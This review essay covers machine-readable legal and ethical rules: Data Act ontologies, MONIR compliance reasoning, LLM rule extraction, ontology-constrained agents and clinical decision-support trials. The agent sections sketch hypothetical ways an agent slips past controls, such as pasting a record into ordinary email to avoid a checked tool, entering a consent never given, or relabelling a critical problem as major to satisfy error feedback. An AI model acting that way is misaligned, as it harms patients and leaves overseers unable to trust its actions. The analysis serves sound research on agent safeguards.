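Another of the three provisions, Article 19(2)(a), is ambiguous. It forbids a public body to use "the data or insights about the economic situation" and production methods of the data holder to develop a competing product. "The data" could mean everything the body received, or only data about the holder's business. In the team's example, a health authority uses a man's health readings to develop a competing app, which is a violation on the first reading but perhaps not on the second. The query adopts the first reading without recording the alternative, so the choice can go unnoticed. DAPRECO would have allowed the alternative to be recorded.

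### How the team evaluated DAOnt

Two reasoners checked the ontology for consistency, and SPARQL queries confirmed that it could answer the competency questions. The OOPS! scanner found minor omissions, which the team had made deliberately, and no critical errors. The team wrote six artificial contracts, covering compliant and non-compliant sharing with consumers, businesses and public bodies. A prototype processed all six in milliseconds and detected the violations.

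Leyva-Sánchez and colleagues contrast this speed with the time a human auditor would need. The comparison leaves out the work of turning contracts and events into graph data, including the judgements about delay and competition. The team wrote both the contracts and the queries, so the test does not show that lawyers would agree with the verdicts. Validation with lawyers and companies is under way, and early feedback suggests that people without technical training find the system hard to use. Someone must update the graph by hand whenever a contract changes.

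### Missing and conflicting evidence

DAOnt's query about Charlie's data treats a missing delivery record as a violation, much as the SHACL check treated a missing consent, so it cannot distinguish a refusal from a lost record. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and Ji, June 2026) proposes a format called MONIR that distinguishes these cases. MONIR is an intermediate step between the text of a technical standard and the answer set program that checks compliance.

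MONIR stores evidence for a fact separately from evidence against it, so a fact can have support on one side, on both or on neither. If the manufacturer's duty to send Charlie the data were the only norm, the results would be:

| Evidence about the delivery | DAOnt query | MONIR verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery record | No violation | Compliant |
| A recorded refusal | Violation | Noncompliant |
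| Nothing | Violation | Undetermined |
| A delivery record, and proof that nothing arrived | No violation | Noncompliant and conflicted |

MONIR can return several verdicts at once, as in the last row, so the user can see both the apparent violation and the reason to doubt it. An organisation can define its own policy for turning evidence into verdicts. Under the standard policy, "undetermined" may appear very often, because it is returned whenever even one norm has no evidence for its conditions. To avoid this with a set like DAPRECO's, which has 347 obligations and permissions, a clerk would have to enter facts about every norm, even the obviously irrelevant ones, or the organisation would need a more selective policy.

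When the evidence is fixed, the time to compute a verdict grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules and data. It is much harder to determine whether some way of filling in missing facts would produce a violation. With k missing facts there are 2ᵏ possibilities, or over a million for 20 missing facts, and no known method avoids exponential growth in every case.

MONIR also handles exceptions. It uses the dependencies between rules to work out the order in which they must run, whereas a person had to do this for the SHACL version of the licence. It rejects sets of rules in which an exception depends, through a chain of rules, on the norm it should block. Unlike the programs that checked the licence, MONIR does not cancel a violation when someone repairs it, so Lena's unauthorised posting would remain a violation after she removed it.

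Yang and colleagues let a language model draft the rules but do not treat its output as an authoritative judgement on compliance. The draft goes through checks for exceptions and a review, and the program then evaluates the resulting rules rather than the model's answer. This makes a mistake easier to locate, but the reviewer may still miss it. Their paper consists of definitions and proofs, with no experiment on how accurately models extract rules.

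### Extracting rules with language models

*EURO-5K* (2026) tests models on one part of this task, finding reporting obligations in EU legislation. Between 85% and 87% of the passages the models flagged were genuine obligations, but they missed some others. In the proposed workflow, software provisionally accepts confident predictions and sends uncertain ones to experts. The experts would therefore not see the missed obligations unless they also read the law. Finding an obligation is also easier than writing it as a rule with the right conditions and exceptions.

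*RegExtract* (2026) is a benchmark for extracting details from regulations on PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals. It contains 976 annotations from 20 documents. Performance varied between models and types of information, and both the extracted values and the passages cited to support them had substantial room for improvement.

Nguyen and colleagues tried the whole task of turning GDPR provisions into machine-readable rules. One AI agent wrote a scenario, a formal rule and the relevant facts. Four others scored the scenario, format, logic and legal content from 0 to 100, and a sample advanced if its average exceeded 70. This threshold is weak because a sample could score zero on legal content and still advance with an average of 75 if its other three scores were perfect.

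In all, 400 samples passed. Human annotators selected 120 that seemed clear and divided them into good and bad cases, which a legal expert then reviewed. The paper does not report how many were good. It also has no measure of how often annotators agreed, because each judged different samples.

One of the model's rules dealt with a company health programme in which the doctor may lawfully process employees' health data and the employer wants the same data for staff planning. The rule treated the whole programme as a single unit, so it wrongly extended the doctor's legal exception to the employer. Another rule dealt with a customer who asked for a copy of her data, and it wrongly made proof of identity a condition of having the right to one. In law, the company may check her identity before sending the data, but she has the right either way. Both rules were logically coherent, so a consistency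 check would not have caught these errors.

Horner and colleagues score completeness separately. In one of their examples, a model correctly listed the circumstances in which a telephone company may close a complaint but left out the general duty to keep complaints open. A program using that set of rules would never forbid closing a complaint. Their measure halves the score of an incomplete set, so this one would still score 50% if all its rules were perfect. Their stricter measure gives credit only to perfect sets.

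*Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) argues that recent models extract information from regulations much more reliably than earlier ones, whose output experts had to check extensively. It also recommends adding only enough structure to help people navigate and analyse the rules, rather than formalising them fully. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a single prompt turns Article 6 of the GDPR into both if-then rules and a PROLEG program, which legal experts then correct. This could save much of the work of writing out the rules, but the experts still have to check them against the law.

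### From law to ethics

Machine-readable ethical rules can rarely be checked against an official text. If the EU amends Article 8 of the GDPR, by contrast, a maintainer can follow DAPRECO's links to the formulas that need revision. The ApplE team had no such text to consult when deciding how many points to deduct for a violated principle. Professional codes and hospital consent policies have agreed wording, so a hospital could encode them much as Robaldo encoded the GDPR, though the wording may not cover the hardest cases.

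The Data Act requires certain contracts between businesses to have fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. DAOnt represents these requirements as three true-or-false values, which someone has to enter, so the encoding may settle little about whether a contract is fair. A court can eventually rule on that for a repair shop's contract, but if a hospital's ontology had a similar value for whether its last intensive care bed was allocated fairly, a utilitarian and an egalitarian might enter different answers, and no court could settle which theory of justice was correct.

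MONIR's label for conflicting evidence would not help much with a disagreement over how much a patient's age should count, because no record can settle that question. By contrast, another delivery record might show whether Charlie received his data. An ontology should therefore store disagreements about values separately from disagreements about facts, or users may keep looking for evidence that cannot exist.

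It would also be harder to measure how accurately a model extracts moral rules than legal ones. The errors in the GDPR study often involved absolute rights, where the model wrote rules that weighed interests against each other although the law allowed no weighing. Ethicists disagree about which moral rights are absolute, so a model's accuracy score would partly depend on who wrote the reference answers.

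DAPRECO's method of storing rival interpretations transfers better to ethics. A company in Spain can follow the Spanish court's ruling, but a hospital has no similar reason to prefer one ethical theory. A program could instead apply each theory to the proposed allocation and show the results to the staff. If the allocation were acceptable under every theory, the staff could proceed without choosing between them.

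## Language-model agents constrained by ontologies

Several of the projects on European law used a language model to draft rules. An ontology can also restrict what a language model does. The model is usually part of an agent, a program in which the model chooses actions and carries them out by calling other programs, known as tools. A hospital's agent might have tools for looking up records, sending emails and ordering drugs.

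Language models are harder to control than the flood robot's planner or an export form. Those programs always give the same response to the same input, and their developers can read the code. A language model may follow an instruction in one conversation but not in the next.

### One request through three designs

Suppose an insurance company asks a hospital for Anna's record, Anna has not consented, and a clerk tells the hospital's language-model agent to send it. The hospital can apply its ontology to this request in three places.

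The simplest design puts the ontology's content in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. A program finds the rules relevant to the request, writes them out as sentences and adds them to the clerk's message. The model then receives the rule that sending a record to an outside organisation requires the patient's consent, and it may well ask the clerk for the consent form. But the model could also assume that the clerk has already obtained consent, or mistake Anna's consent to treatment for consent to share her record, and the email tool would still send the record.

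Another design checks the model's output before it takes effect. For example, the model drafts an email, and a program translates the draft into facts, such as that disclosure-18 shares record-5 with the insurer. A check against the hospital's SHACL shape then finds no consent and blocks the email. A breach can pass if the translation is wrong. The program may not recognise an attachment named scan-0412.pdf as a patient's record, in which case it creates no disclosure to check. Checks can also apply to tool calls instead of text. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology to check each call before it runs.

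The strictest design takes away the general email tool and gives the agent only actions that a program has generated, or compiled, from the ontology. To send a record, the agent has to make a call such as:

```
send_record(record = record-5, recipient = insurer, consent = ...)
```

The function looks up Anna's consent and sends the record only if she consented to this recipient. The model can no longer send the record just by overlooking an instruction in its prompt. But if the model also has a tool for entering consents, it might enter one that Anna never gave, and the function would accept it. If the hospital leaves the email tool in place for other work, the model can also paste the record into an ordinary email, which the function doesn't check.

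### A business ontology in the prompt

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, tested the first design on a business-agent platform that Tuan developed. Its ontology has three parts. The role part describes how someone in a given job makes decisions, which figures they watch and what they may approve. The domain part contains an industry's terms, its regulations and the normal ranges of its business metrics. The interaction part covers who hands work to whom and who must approve it.

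When a request arrives, the platform selects the relevant entries and adds them to the prompt as text. By default, this text is limited to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). If it is too long, the platform first cuts the interaction part, which contains the rules about who must approve an action. In the experiment, the text was 2,800 to 3,200 tokens long, so the default limit would have removed some of it.

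No reasoner applies these rules. Tuan and Sanyal call the arrangement asymmetric because it controls the model's input but not its output. An agent can therefore receive all the right rules and still break them.

The experiment used 50 tasks, ten from each of five industries. The tasks asked models to explain terms, interpret business metrics, identify regulations or analyse a problem from the viewpoint of a particular job. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B) did every task three times under four conditions, which produced 1,800 answers. In one condition the model received no information about the industry. In another it received eight paragraphs of plain text taken from the same source documents as the ontology. The remaining two used the ontology, either alone or with a further model call that scored the answer's quality. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded all the answers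 from 0 to 1, using an answer key derived from the ontology. Its own average grades were:

| Industry | No information | Plain text | Ontology | Ontology and quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Health care | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
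| Average | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The ontology produced statistically significant improvements in metric accuracy and role consistency for all three models. Metric accuracy, which measures whether the figures in an answer fall within the ontology's ranges, rose from 0.37 to 0.74. Role consistency measures how well an answer suits the job in question. The use of terminology did not improve significantly for any model.

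Regulatory compliance is the measure that sounds closest to a norm. The improvement over providing no information was significant for Qwen but not for Claude or Gemma. The measure is calculated as the share of the regulations cited in an answer that appear in the ontology's list, so it has little to do with whether the answer obeys them. An answer could correctly name the American health privacy law, tell the clerk to send Anna's record anyway, and still receive a perfect score.

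The ontology made some answers worse. On a question about the security standard for payment cards, Claude scored 1.00 both without help and with the plain text, but 0.42 with the ontology. Tuan and Sanyal suspect that the added text interferes with what a model already knows. They conclude that an ontology helps most where training data are sparse. This fits the results for the Vietnamese industries, where the gains were more than twice as large as in the others. If they are right, a hospital should tell its agent about its own limit of 30 opioid tablets, but a general reminder to respect autonomy may add nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and a newer model that knows more about these industries might gain less from the same ontology.

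### Plain text and the limits of the scores

The plain text did at least as well as the ontology overall, averaging 0.83 against 0.77, although it was about a third shorter. The differences were not statistically significant for Claude, and the ontology's only significant advantage was in role consistency for Gemma. Tuan and Sanyal point out that their plain text was unusually well organised and that a company's ordinary documents would probably have done worse. The caveat is fair, but it also suggests that the models benefited from the content and not from its formal structure.

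Research on retrieval supports the same conclusion. Many systems search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt, and some first organise the collection as a graph. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) notes that the graph versions often perform no better than the ordinary ones.

Tuan and Sanyal reply that ontologies can do things that plain text cannot, such as define approval chains and let software check an answer. The argument is reasonable, but they have proposed the checking, not built it. The fourth condition in their experiment added a model call that only scored answers and flagged poor ones without changing them. It could hardly have raised the grades, and it was not a test of the proposed checking.

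The proposed check would also need more work before it could enforce a norm. For an answer a and an ontology O, Tuan and Sanyal define:

```
valid(a, O)  ⟺  O ⊭ ¬a
```

An answer is valid unless the ontology implies that it is false. If the agent writes "I have sent Anna's record to the insurer" and the statement is true, the answer is valid even if sending the record was forbidden. Rewording the answer as "I was permitted to send the record" does not solve the problem. Under the open-world assumption, Anna may have consented even if the ontology does not record it, so the ontology does not imply that the agent lacked permission.

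The grades call for caution because Claude Sonnet 4 graded its own answers along with those of the other models, and no human expert checked the grading. The answer key also came from the ontology in the prompt, so a model could score well by repeating the prompt. If the ontology contained a wrong range for some metric, a model that copied the error would have scored higher than one that gave the correct range. The experiment therefore shows that models use the information they receive, but not that the information made their answers more correct.

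Tuan and Sanyal cite earlier research in which language-model judges agreed with specialists on only 64% to 68% of expert tasks. They estimate that 35% disagreement would reduce the gain in metric accuracy from 0.37 to 0.24. This amounts to multiplying the gain by 0.65, which allows for random mistakes but not for a judge that prefers the ontology's own wording. The many runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because each measure is based on only 15 or 20 different tasks. The paper also gives Claude's average gain as 0.19 in one place and 0.15 in another.

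### An ontology compiled into tools

Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, built a system of the strictest kind, which reads chemistry papers and records their content in a knowledge graph. A language model first reads the ontology and writes Python functions for creating and linking the things it describes. A second agent then reads the papers and can change the graph only by calling these functions.

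The functions check each call against the ontology's axioms to detect errors such as a missing required field or a value of the wrong type. Comments in the ontology, such as advice on what counts as a separate step, become instructions in the agent's prompt, so the agent can fail to follow them.

Compiling an axiom in this way changes what it does. When the hospital's author wrote in OWL that every disclosure has a consent, the reasoner inferred a consent that nobody had seen. As a compiled function, the same axiom would require the caller to supply the consent, as the author intended. But a language model writes the function, and it could get the check wrong even when the ontology is correct.

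One paper in the collection states that the chemists heated a mixture "at 120 C for 12 h". The agent records the temperature as follows:

1. It calls the temperature tool with the value 120 and the unit "C".
2. The tool refuses, because "C" is not a unit in the ontology, and returns the permitted values, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin".
3. The agent calls the tool again with "degree Celsius", and the tool adds the temperature to the graph.

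If the agent had chosen "kelvin", the unit check would have accepted that too, and the graph would have described a reaction at −153 °C. The check verifies only that a unit is allowed, not that the chemists used it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 30 papers about making metal-organic polyhedra, which are cage-like molecules. GPT-4.1 read the papers, GPT-4o built the graph, and GPT-5 wrote the tools and worked out the molecules' building blocks. Human annotators had recorded 6,705 items from the papers. A program retrieved the system's records from the graph with fixed queries and compared them with the human records field by field, counting only exact matches after minor formatting changes.

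The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the system's items that were right) with recall (the share of the human items that it found):

```
F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
```

For the steps of a synthesis, a precision of 0.831 and a recall of 0.855 give an F1 of 0.843. Over all categories the system scored 0.826. The researchers then disabled the code that checked the agent's calls and reported errors to it, and ran the system again:

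| Category | Human items | F1 with feedback | F1 without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis steps | 4,940 | 0.843 | 0.572 |
| Measurements of the product | 926 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Chemicals | 675 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| Building blocks | 164 | 0.771 | 0.768 |

Without feedback, the agent more often numbered the steps wrongly, split one step into several or left placeholder values in the record. The other categories barely changed. Steps have an order and many fields, so they probably give the agent more opportunities to break a constraint.

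This is stronger evidence than the business experiment that a constraint changes a system's output, because people supplied the correct answers and no language model graded the results. But it is evidence about the feedback rather than the ontology as a whole, because both versions used tools and prompts from the ontology, and Zhou and colleagues did not test a version without it. The scoring also counts an item only if the graph stores it in the form the ontology prescribes, so some of the fall in the score for steps may come from badly formed records of steps that the agent had understood correctly.

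Experiments that remove an ontology altogether exist for other kinds of tasks. In *Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models* (2025), a model judges whether proposed facts are true, and the ontology influenced its performance by between 16% and 20%.

The result for chemicals shows a limit of compiled tools. Every chemical the system recorded was right, but it found only 393 of the 675. The tools check only the calls the agent makes, so leaving out a chemical violates no constraint. In a hospital, such tools could stop an agent from sending a record without consent, but they could not make it report an infection to the health authority if it never called the reporting tool. To enforce such an obligation, the hospital needs a separate program or a person to notice that the report is overdue.

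The method is cheap once an ontology exists. Writing the tools and prompts cost $5.70 in model fees, and processing each paper cost $3.35 on average. Zhou and colleagues tested one set of chemical ontologies on one kind of paper and have not yet revised the ontology and rerun the process, so it is unknown whether the method stays cheap as rules change.

### Built-in compliance and monitoring

Drug factories have strict procedures for handling problems such as a delivery of contaminated raw material. Staff must classify how serious the problem is, contain it, find the cause and propose a correction, which someone other than the investigator must approve. In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) argue that a formal model of the procedure should limit an agent doing this work to the steps allowed at each point, rather than leaving the agent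 to decide for itself which step comes next. They call this compliance-by-construction.

They argue mainly that monitoring can come too late. A monitor may catch an agent that skipped an approval, but in a regulated industry the skipped approval is already a violation that an inspector can hold against the company. A procedure that doesn't let the agent continue without the approval prevents the violation.

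The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because a monitor that inspects each action before it runs can also prevent violations. Building compliance into the procedure still seems stronger for rules about order and approval, since the procedure only has to list the right actions, while a monitor has to detect every wrong one, including those its developers never imagined.

This kind of checking is much weaker for rules that depend on judgement. In one of Rombach and colleagues' examples, a language model must classify a problem as minor, major or critical, and the company must notify the regulator of any critical problem. The software checks that the model has chosen one of the three labels and that a critical label leads to a notification. If the model labels a dangerous contamination as minor, its answer passes both checks and the company does not notify the regulator.

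The error messages could even encourage this. When an answer breaks a rule, the software tells the model which rule it broke and asks again. A model that answered "critical" without preparing a notification could then satisfy the rule by preparing one or by changing its answer to "major".

Rombach and colleagues accept that structure cannot catch errors of judgement, so they regard monitoring as essential. Software cannot formally verify the most useful conditions, such as the requirement that a correction remove the cause of the problem. They suggest that the agent pass a case to a person when the model is uncertain. This would help with hard cases where the model's uncertainty is detected, but not with mistakes it makes with high confidence.

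Monitoring is also necessary because the rules may be wrong. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews research on why people are held accountable. Control is one purpose, but accountability also helps organisations learn and adjust their norms. Suppose the hospital compiled its consent rule into a tool and forgot the exception for emergencies. The tool would refuse even urgent requests, and the hospital's records would show perfect compliance. Somebody would have to review the refused calls to discover that the rule needed changing.

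The case for compliance-by-construction remains theoretical. Rombach and colleagues present a research agenda with no experiment, and say that the approach has yet to be shown to work in practice. They assume that an organisation already keeps a formal model of its procedures. Drug manufacturers do, but few hospitals will have one for deciding whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

### Moral principles and graphs of values

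The two experiments mostly concern domain rules, such as which units a temperature can have or what range is normal for a business metric. Rules about approvals and notifications are compliance rules, set by a regulator or an employer. Neither experiment tested an ethical norm. The results should carry over best to ethical norms with a clear condition, such as the need for consent, because a tool can check for consent much as it checks for a unit. They provide little evidence about norms that require weighing values against each other, where people disagree about the right answer.

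The closest experiments give models moral principles as text. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) compares simple prompts with prompts built on systems of values and ethical theories, across 12 open models and four collections of moral scenarios. The structured prompts significantly improved the models' performance, and prompt quality mattered more than model size. *EthicMind* (2026) describes a system for conversations with both an emotional and an ethical side. The system's scores for ethical guidance fell markedly when its developers removed the short moral rules it normally uses.

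Both results suggest that written principles change a model's answers to moral problems. They do not show that an agent with tools would act differently, and neither system uses a graph. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) uses graphs of how values influence one another to predict how a prompt will affect a model, not to constrain its decisions. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that gave a language model a graph of values or moral principles and compared its decisions with and without the graph.

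Work on other kinds of graph shows that such an experiment would need more than one comparison. *GraphDx* (2026) tests an agent that diagnoses patients with the help of a medical knowledge graph. The agent scored 7.51 originally, 8.39 with information from the real graph, and 8.00 with a graph summary that the language model had made up, so more than half of the improvement did not require real medical knowledge. *Learning to Deny* (2026) gives models that interpret video a graph of causes and effects. Shuffling the links in the graph made little difference to models without extra training, which suggests that they hardly used its structure.

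Researchers could test a graph of values by giving a model the same dilemmas under four conditions: no stated values, the values in plain sentences, the graph, and a graph with altered links. For example, a competent adult's refusal might override the benefit of a transfusion in the original graph, and the benefit might override the refusal in the altered one. A model that relied on the graph would accept the refusal when given the original and advise treatment when given the altered version. If it gave the same advice with both graphs, the link had no effect on its decision.

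## Encoded rules in hospitals and their effect on clinicians

The chemistry agent had to try again when a tool rejected its entry, but a doctor can usually dismiss a warning from hospital software. An encoded rule may therefore be correct and still not change what the doctor does. Hospitals have used such software for more than half a century, and it is now common enough that researchers have run many controlled trials of it, whereas none of the ethics ontologies or advisers discussed so far has been tested in one.

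### What ontologies do in clinical systems

*Ontologies Applied in Clinical Decision Support System Rules* (Jing, Min and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 81 publications selected from 1,235. Each described a system with an ontology, a set of rules, and an existing or planned link to a health information system such as electronic patient records. Hospitals or clinics had put 31 of the systems into production, and 30 were prototypes. More than a third dealt with chronic conditions such as diabetes, and 13 with prescribing.

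In most systems, the ontology supplied medical knowledge. For example, if an ontology classifies warfarin as an anticoagulant, a rule about anticoagulants applies to warfarin without naming it. In other systems, the ontology specified the rules, or both the rules and the medical knowledge. The rules most often came from clinical practice guidelines, the recommendations that medical bodies publish for treating particular conditions.

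Jing and colleagues examined whether ontologies help hospitals share and maintain rules, because writing and updating rules takes specially trained staff and a lot of time. They found no system in which an ontology played a central part in either task. Their review doesn't give the number of studies that measured use or patient outcomes, because they considered measures of effect irrelevant to a review of how systems are designed and built. The publications they reviewed commonly left out how an evaluation was done and who did it, and only about a quarter mentioned expert validation of the ontology. Sadeghi-Ghyassi, Damanabi and colleagues (2022), in *How are ontologies implemented to represent clinical practice guidelines*, planned a similar review that would assess the benefit of ontologies, but through expert opinion.

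The number of clinical rules can grow quickly. In *Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations*, Seneviratne, Das and colleagues (2023) encoded the American criteria for deciding how advanced a breast cancer is. They extracted 19 criteria from the seventh edition of the manual and 407 from the eighth, which added the tumour's grade and biological markers to its size and spread. They used scripts to turn the criteria into OWL axioms instead of writing them by hand. They also built an ontology that links each rule to the guideline and research behind it, much as DAPRECO links its formulas to paragraphs of the GDPR. Automatic extraction works well for regular combinations of test results, but a hospital's policy on refusals of treatment is unlikely to be that regular.

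### Fifty-nine recommendations and one patient

*A Personalized Ontology-Based Decision Support System for Complex Chronic Patients* (Román-Villarán, Alvarez-Romero and colleagues, 2022) describes PITeS-TIiSS, a system built in Seville for older people who have several chronic diseases and take at least five drugs a day. Each disease has its own guideline, and a doctor who follows all of them may prescribe a dangerous combination of drugs. The first version covers patients who have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, and take anticoagulants to prevent blood clots.

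Two specialists in medical informatics searched guidelines and prescribing criteria for terms such as "anticoagulants", and wrote what they found as if-then rules. Clinicians checked the rules before the team entered them in an ontology. Two of them have roughly this form:

```
takes(ticlopidine)  →  stop it in any case

atrialFibrillation ∧ (mitralStenosis ∨ mechanicalValve)
    →  do not prescribe the newer oral anticoagulants
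```

The doctor answers questions about the patient, and the software shows every recommendation whose conditions hold, with the relevant guideline page and the strength of the evidence. If an answer is missing, the software tries each possible answer and shows the doctor whether it would affect the advice. This is more helpful than the OWL reasoner, which drew no conclusion about disclosure-17, or the SHACL check, which reported a violation, because the doctor learns which missing facts are worth finding out.

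The team encoded 59 recommendations and tested the system on the records of one past patient, a 70-year-old man who was taking both an anticoagulant and aspirin. The system displayed nine recommendations, including one to stop the aspirin. A primary care professional checked the patient's data, read the recommendations and concluded that she would follow all of them.

Her agreement is less informative than it sounds. One recommendation was to reduce the anticoagulant "if the patient is taking amiodarone", a heart drug that was not on his list. The rule checked only for the anticoagulant and left the amiodarone condition in the text, so she could comply by doing nothing. Another began "Moderate alcohol consumption is recommended", which presumably meant that he should limit his drinking, though it could be read as advice to drink.

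Even agreement on the aspirin is not a decision effect, which in this case would be:

```
effect = P(stops aspirin | sees advice) − P(stops aspirin | sees no advice)
```

Suppose 100 doctors see the advice and 96 stop the aspirin. The advice changed six decisions if 90 would have stopped it anyway, but 76 if only 20 would have. Agreement is 96% in both cases. A retrospective study in which everyone sees the advice measures only how many doctors say they would stop the aspirin after seeing it. Agreeing with a recommendation on a screen is easier than stopping a colleague's prescription while the patient asks why. METHAD's agreement with ethicists has the same limitation.

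Román-Villarán and colleagues acknowledge that one case cannot establish that the system works. The system also had no connection to the hospital's patient records, so a busy doctor would have had to enter the information by hand. The researchers planned to address both problems in a later project.

### Blood pressure in an ontology-driven system

*Pathway-Driven Coordinated Telehealth System for Management of Patients* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that started in 2015 in Ningxia, a region of China. By the time of the study, 6,964 patients had used it. An ontology describes the tasks involved in caring for people with high blood pressure, diabetes or chronic lung disease, and SWRL rules turn each patient's data into a plan. For example, the system schedules a follow-up every three months for patients whose blood pressure is on target and every two to four weeks for the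 others.

For someone with both high blood pressure and diabetes, the software ran the rules for each disease and then used another set to merge the two plans and remove conflicts. It supported no other combination. Three diseases allow four combinations of two or more, and ten allow 1,013. If each combination needed its own merging rules, they would soon outnumber the rules for individual diseases.

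Among 1,140 patients with readings at the start and a month later, average systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) fell from 132.1 to 128.4. Only 214 patients had readings at the start and a year later. Their average fell from 130.4 to 128.2, but people who keep measuring their blood pressure for a year may also take better care of themselves in other ways.

Wang and colleagues therefore also compared patients who had recently had a follow-up or a call about an abnormal reading with similar patients who had gone two weeks without either. They estimated that this contact lowered systolic pressure by 5.2 to 5.5 points. Their method adjusts for four factors, including age and recent warnings, but it cannot rule out other differences between the groups, which randomisation would tend to even out. For instance, a lower reading is likely to follow an unusually high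 one whether or not anyone calls.

The study measured what happened to patients, which few projects in this field have done. However, it compared contact with a doctor or nurse to no contact. If a nurse had made the same calls from a list in a spreadsheet, blood pressure might have fallen just as much.

### Controlled trials of decision support

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2020) combines the results of many controlled trials that compared clinicians or patients who had a decision-support system with others who did not. It measures absolute improvements in the percentage of patients who received the care the system recommended. Using absolute improvements matters because a rise from 2% to 4% doubles the rate, but only two more patients in every hundred receive the recommended care.

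The meta-analysis covered 122 trials. SPS, a British pharmacy information service, puts the total number of patients at 1,203,053 and describes most of the improvements in care as small to moderate. In an accompanying editorial, Sarkar called the systems' performance disappointing and noted that their effects varied widely from trial to trial. Only 30 trials included clinical outcomes, which did not improve significantly.

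These trials tested encoded clinical rules, mostly without ontologies. They are good evidence that a rule on a screen can change what clinicians do, but they do not show how much an ontology would add. Their rules also tend to be less disputed than ethical ones. Few doctors object in principle to a reminder about a kidney test, though they may think a particular patient does not need it.

Because the effects vary so much, the average is a poor guide for a hospital considering one system. Some of the variation may come from whether clinicians use the system. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes a 2022 meta-analysis by Kouri and colleagues, which estimated uptake at 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake. It was higher where developers had formally evaluated the availability and quality of the patient data that the advice depended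 on. Ethical advice may lack such data, because hospitals often have no record of what a patient wants.

Earlier trials also showed a gap between care and outcomes. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, a review of trials published up to January 2010, found improvements in the process of care in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it, but benefits to patients in only 11 of 36. A system may lead doctors to order more tests without improving their patients' health, for example if the results rarely change the treatment. Similarly, a program could lead doctors to record the wishes of more patients without changing how often anyone follows them.

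### Why doctors override alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, many systems interrupt with an alert about an allergy, a dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, reports average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

Overriding an alert is often the right decision. In the same review, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes a study of American primary care practices in which reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who dismissed alerts most often. The reviewers considered 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. Some of the others exposed patients to serious risks, such as heart damage.

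Poor alerts are part of the problem. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where, from 2019 to 2021, software generated 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Almost half of the alerts concerned the same combination of two types of anticoagulant. The software caused false alarms by checking too long a period, so it could presumably flag drugs a patient had taken one after the other rather than together. It also ignored details about individual patients, such as heart rhythm measurements.

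An ethical warning could fail in the same way. Suppose the hospital's SHACL shape flags 1,000 disclosures for missing consent, but in 950 of them the patient signed a form that nobody entered. Clerks will soon learn that most of the warnings are false and may start dismissing all of them, including the 50 that are correct. An ontology that represents emergencies and different kinds of consent could reduce the false alarms, but only if the hospital has recorded the relevant facts.

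Deciding which ethical overrides were appropriate would also be harder. The experts who judged drug alerts agreed closely, with kappa scores (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.79 and 0.97. Ethicists would probably agree less about whether a doctor was right to dismiss a warning about a patient's autonomy because the patient seemed confused.

### Prompting conversations with seriously ill patients

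Some prompts concern clear ethical duties. Doctors should ask seriously ill patients what they understand about their illness and what they want from treatment, because doctors cannot respect wishes they don't know. Yet most people with cancer die without a record of such a conversation.

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested prompts for these conversations in a randomised trial with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine cancer clinics in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They combined the two smallest clinics, which left eight groups. All eight began without the prompts, and every four weeks two more groups, in random order, began to receive them. This stepped-wedge design gives every clinic the prompts eventually while still allowing a comparison.

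The prompts had three parts. Each week, clinicians received an email about how many of these conversations they had held and how they compared with their colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week whom a machine-learning model considered most likely to die within 180 days. On the morning of each appointment, the clinician also received a text message suggesting a conversation. The rule for sending it was roughly:

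```
appointmentToday(p, c) ∧ risk(p) ≥ 10% ∧ amongSixHighest(p, c)
  ∧ not conversationInLastTwoMonths(p) ∧ not optedOut(c, p)
    →  remind(c, p)
```

Clinicians therefore received a reminder by default and had to act to prevent it. The researchers counted conversations that the clinicians documented with a standard template within 28 days of the appointment:

| Appointments | Before the prompts | With the prompts | Adjusted difference |
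|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 155 of 12,170 (1.3%) | 632 of 13,889 (4.6%) | 3.3 points |
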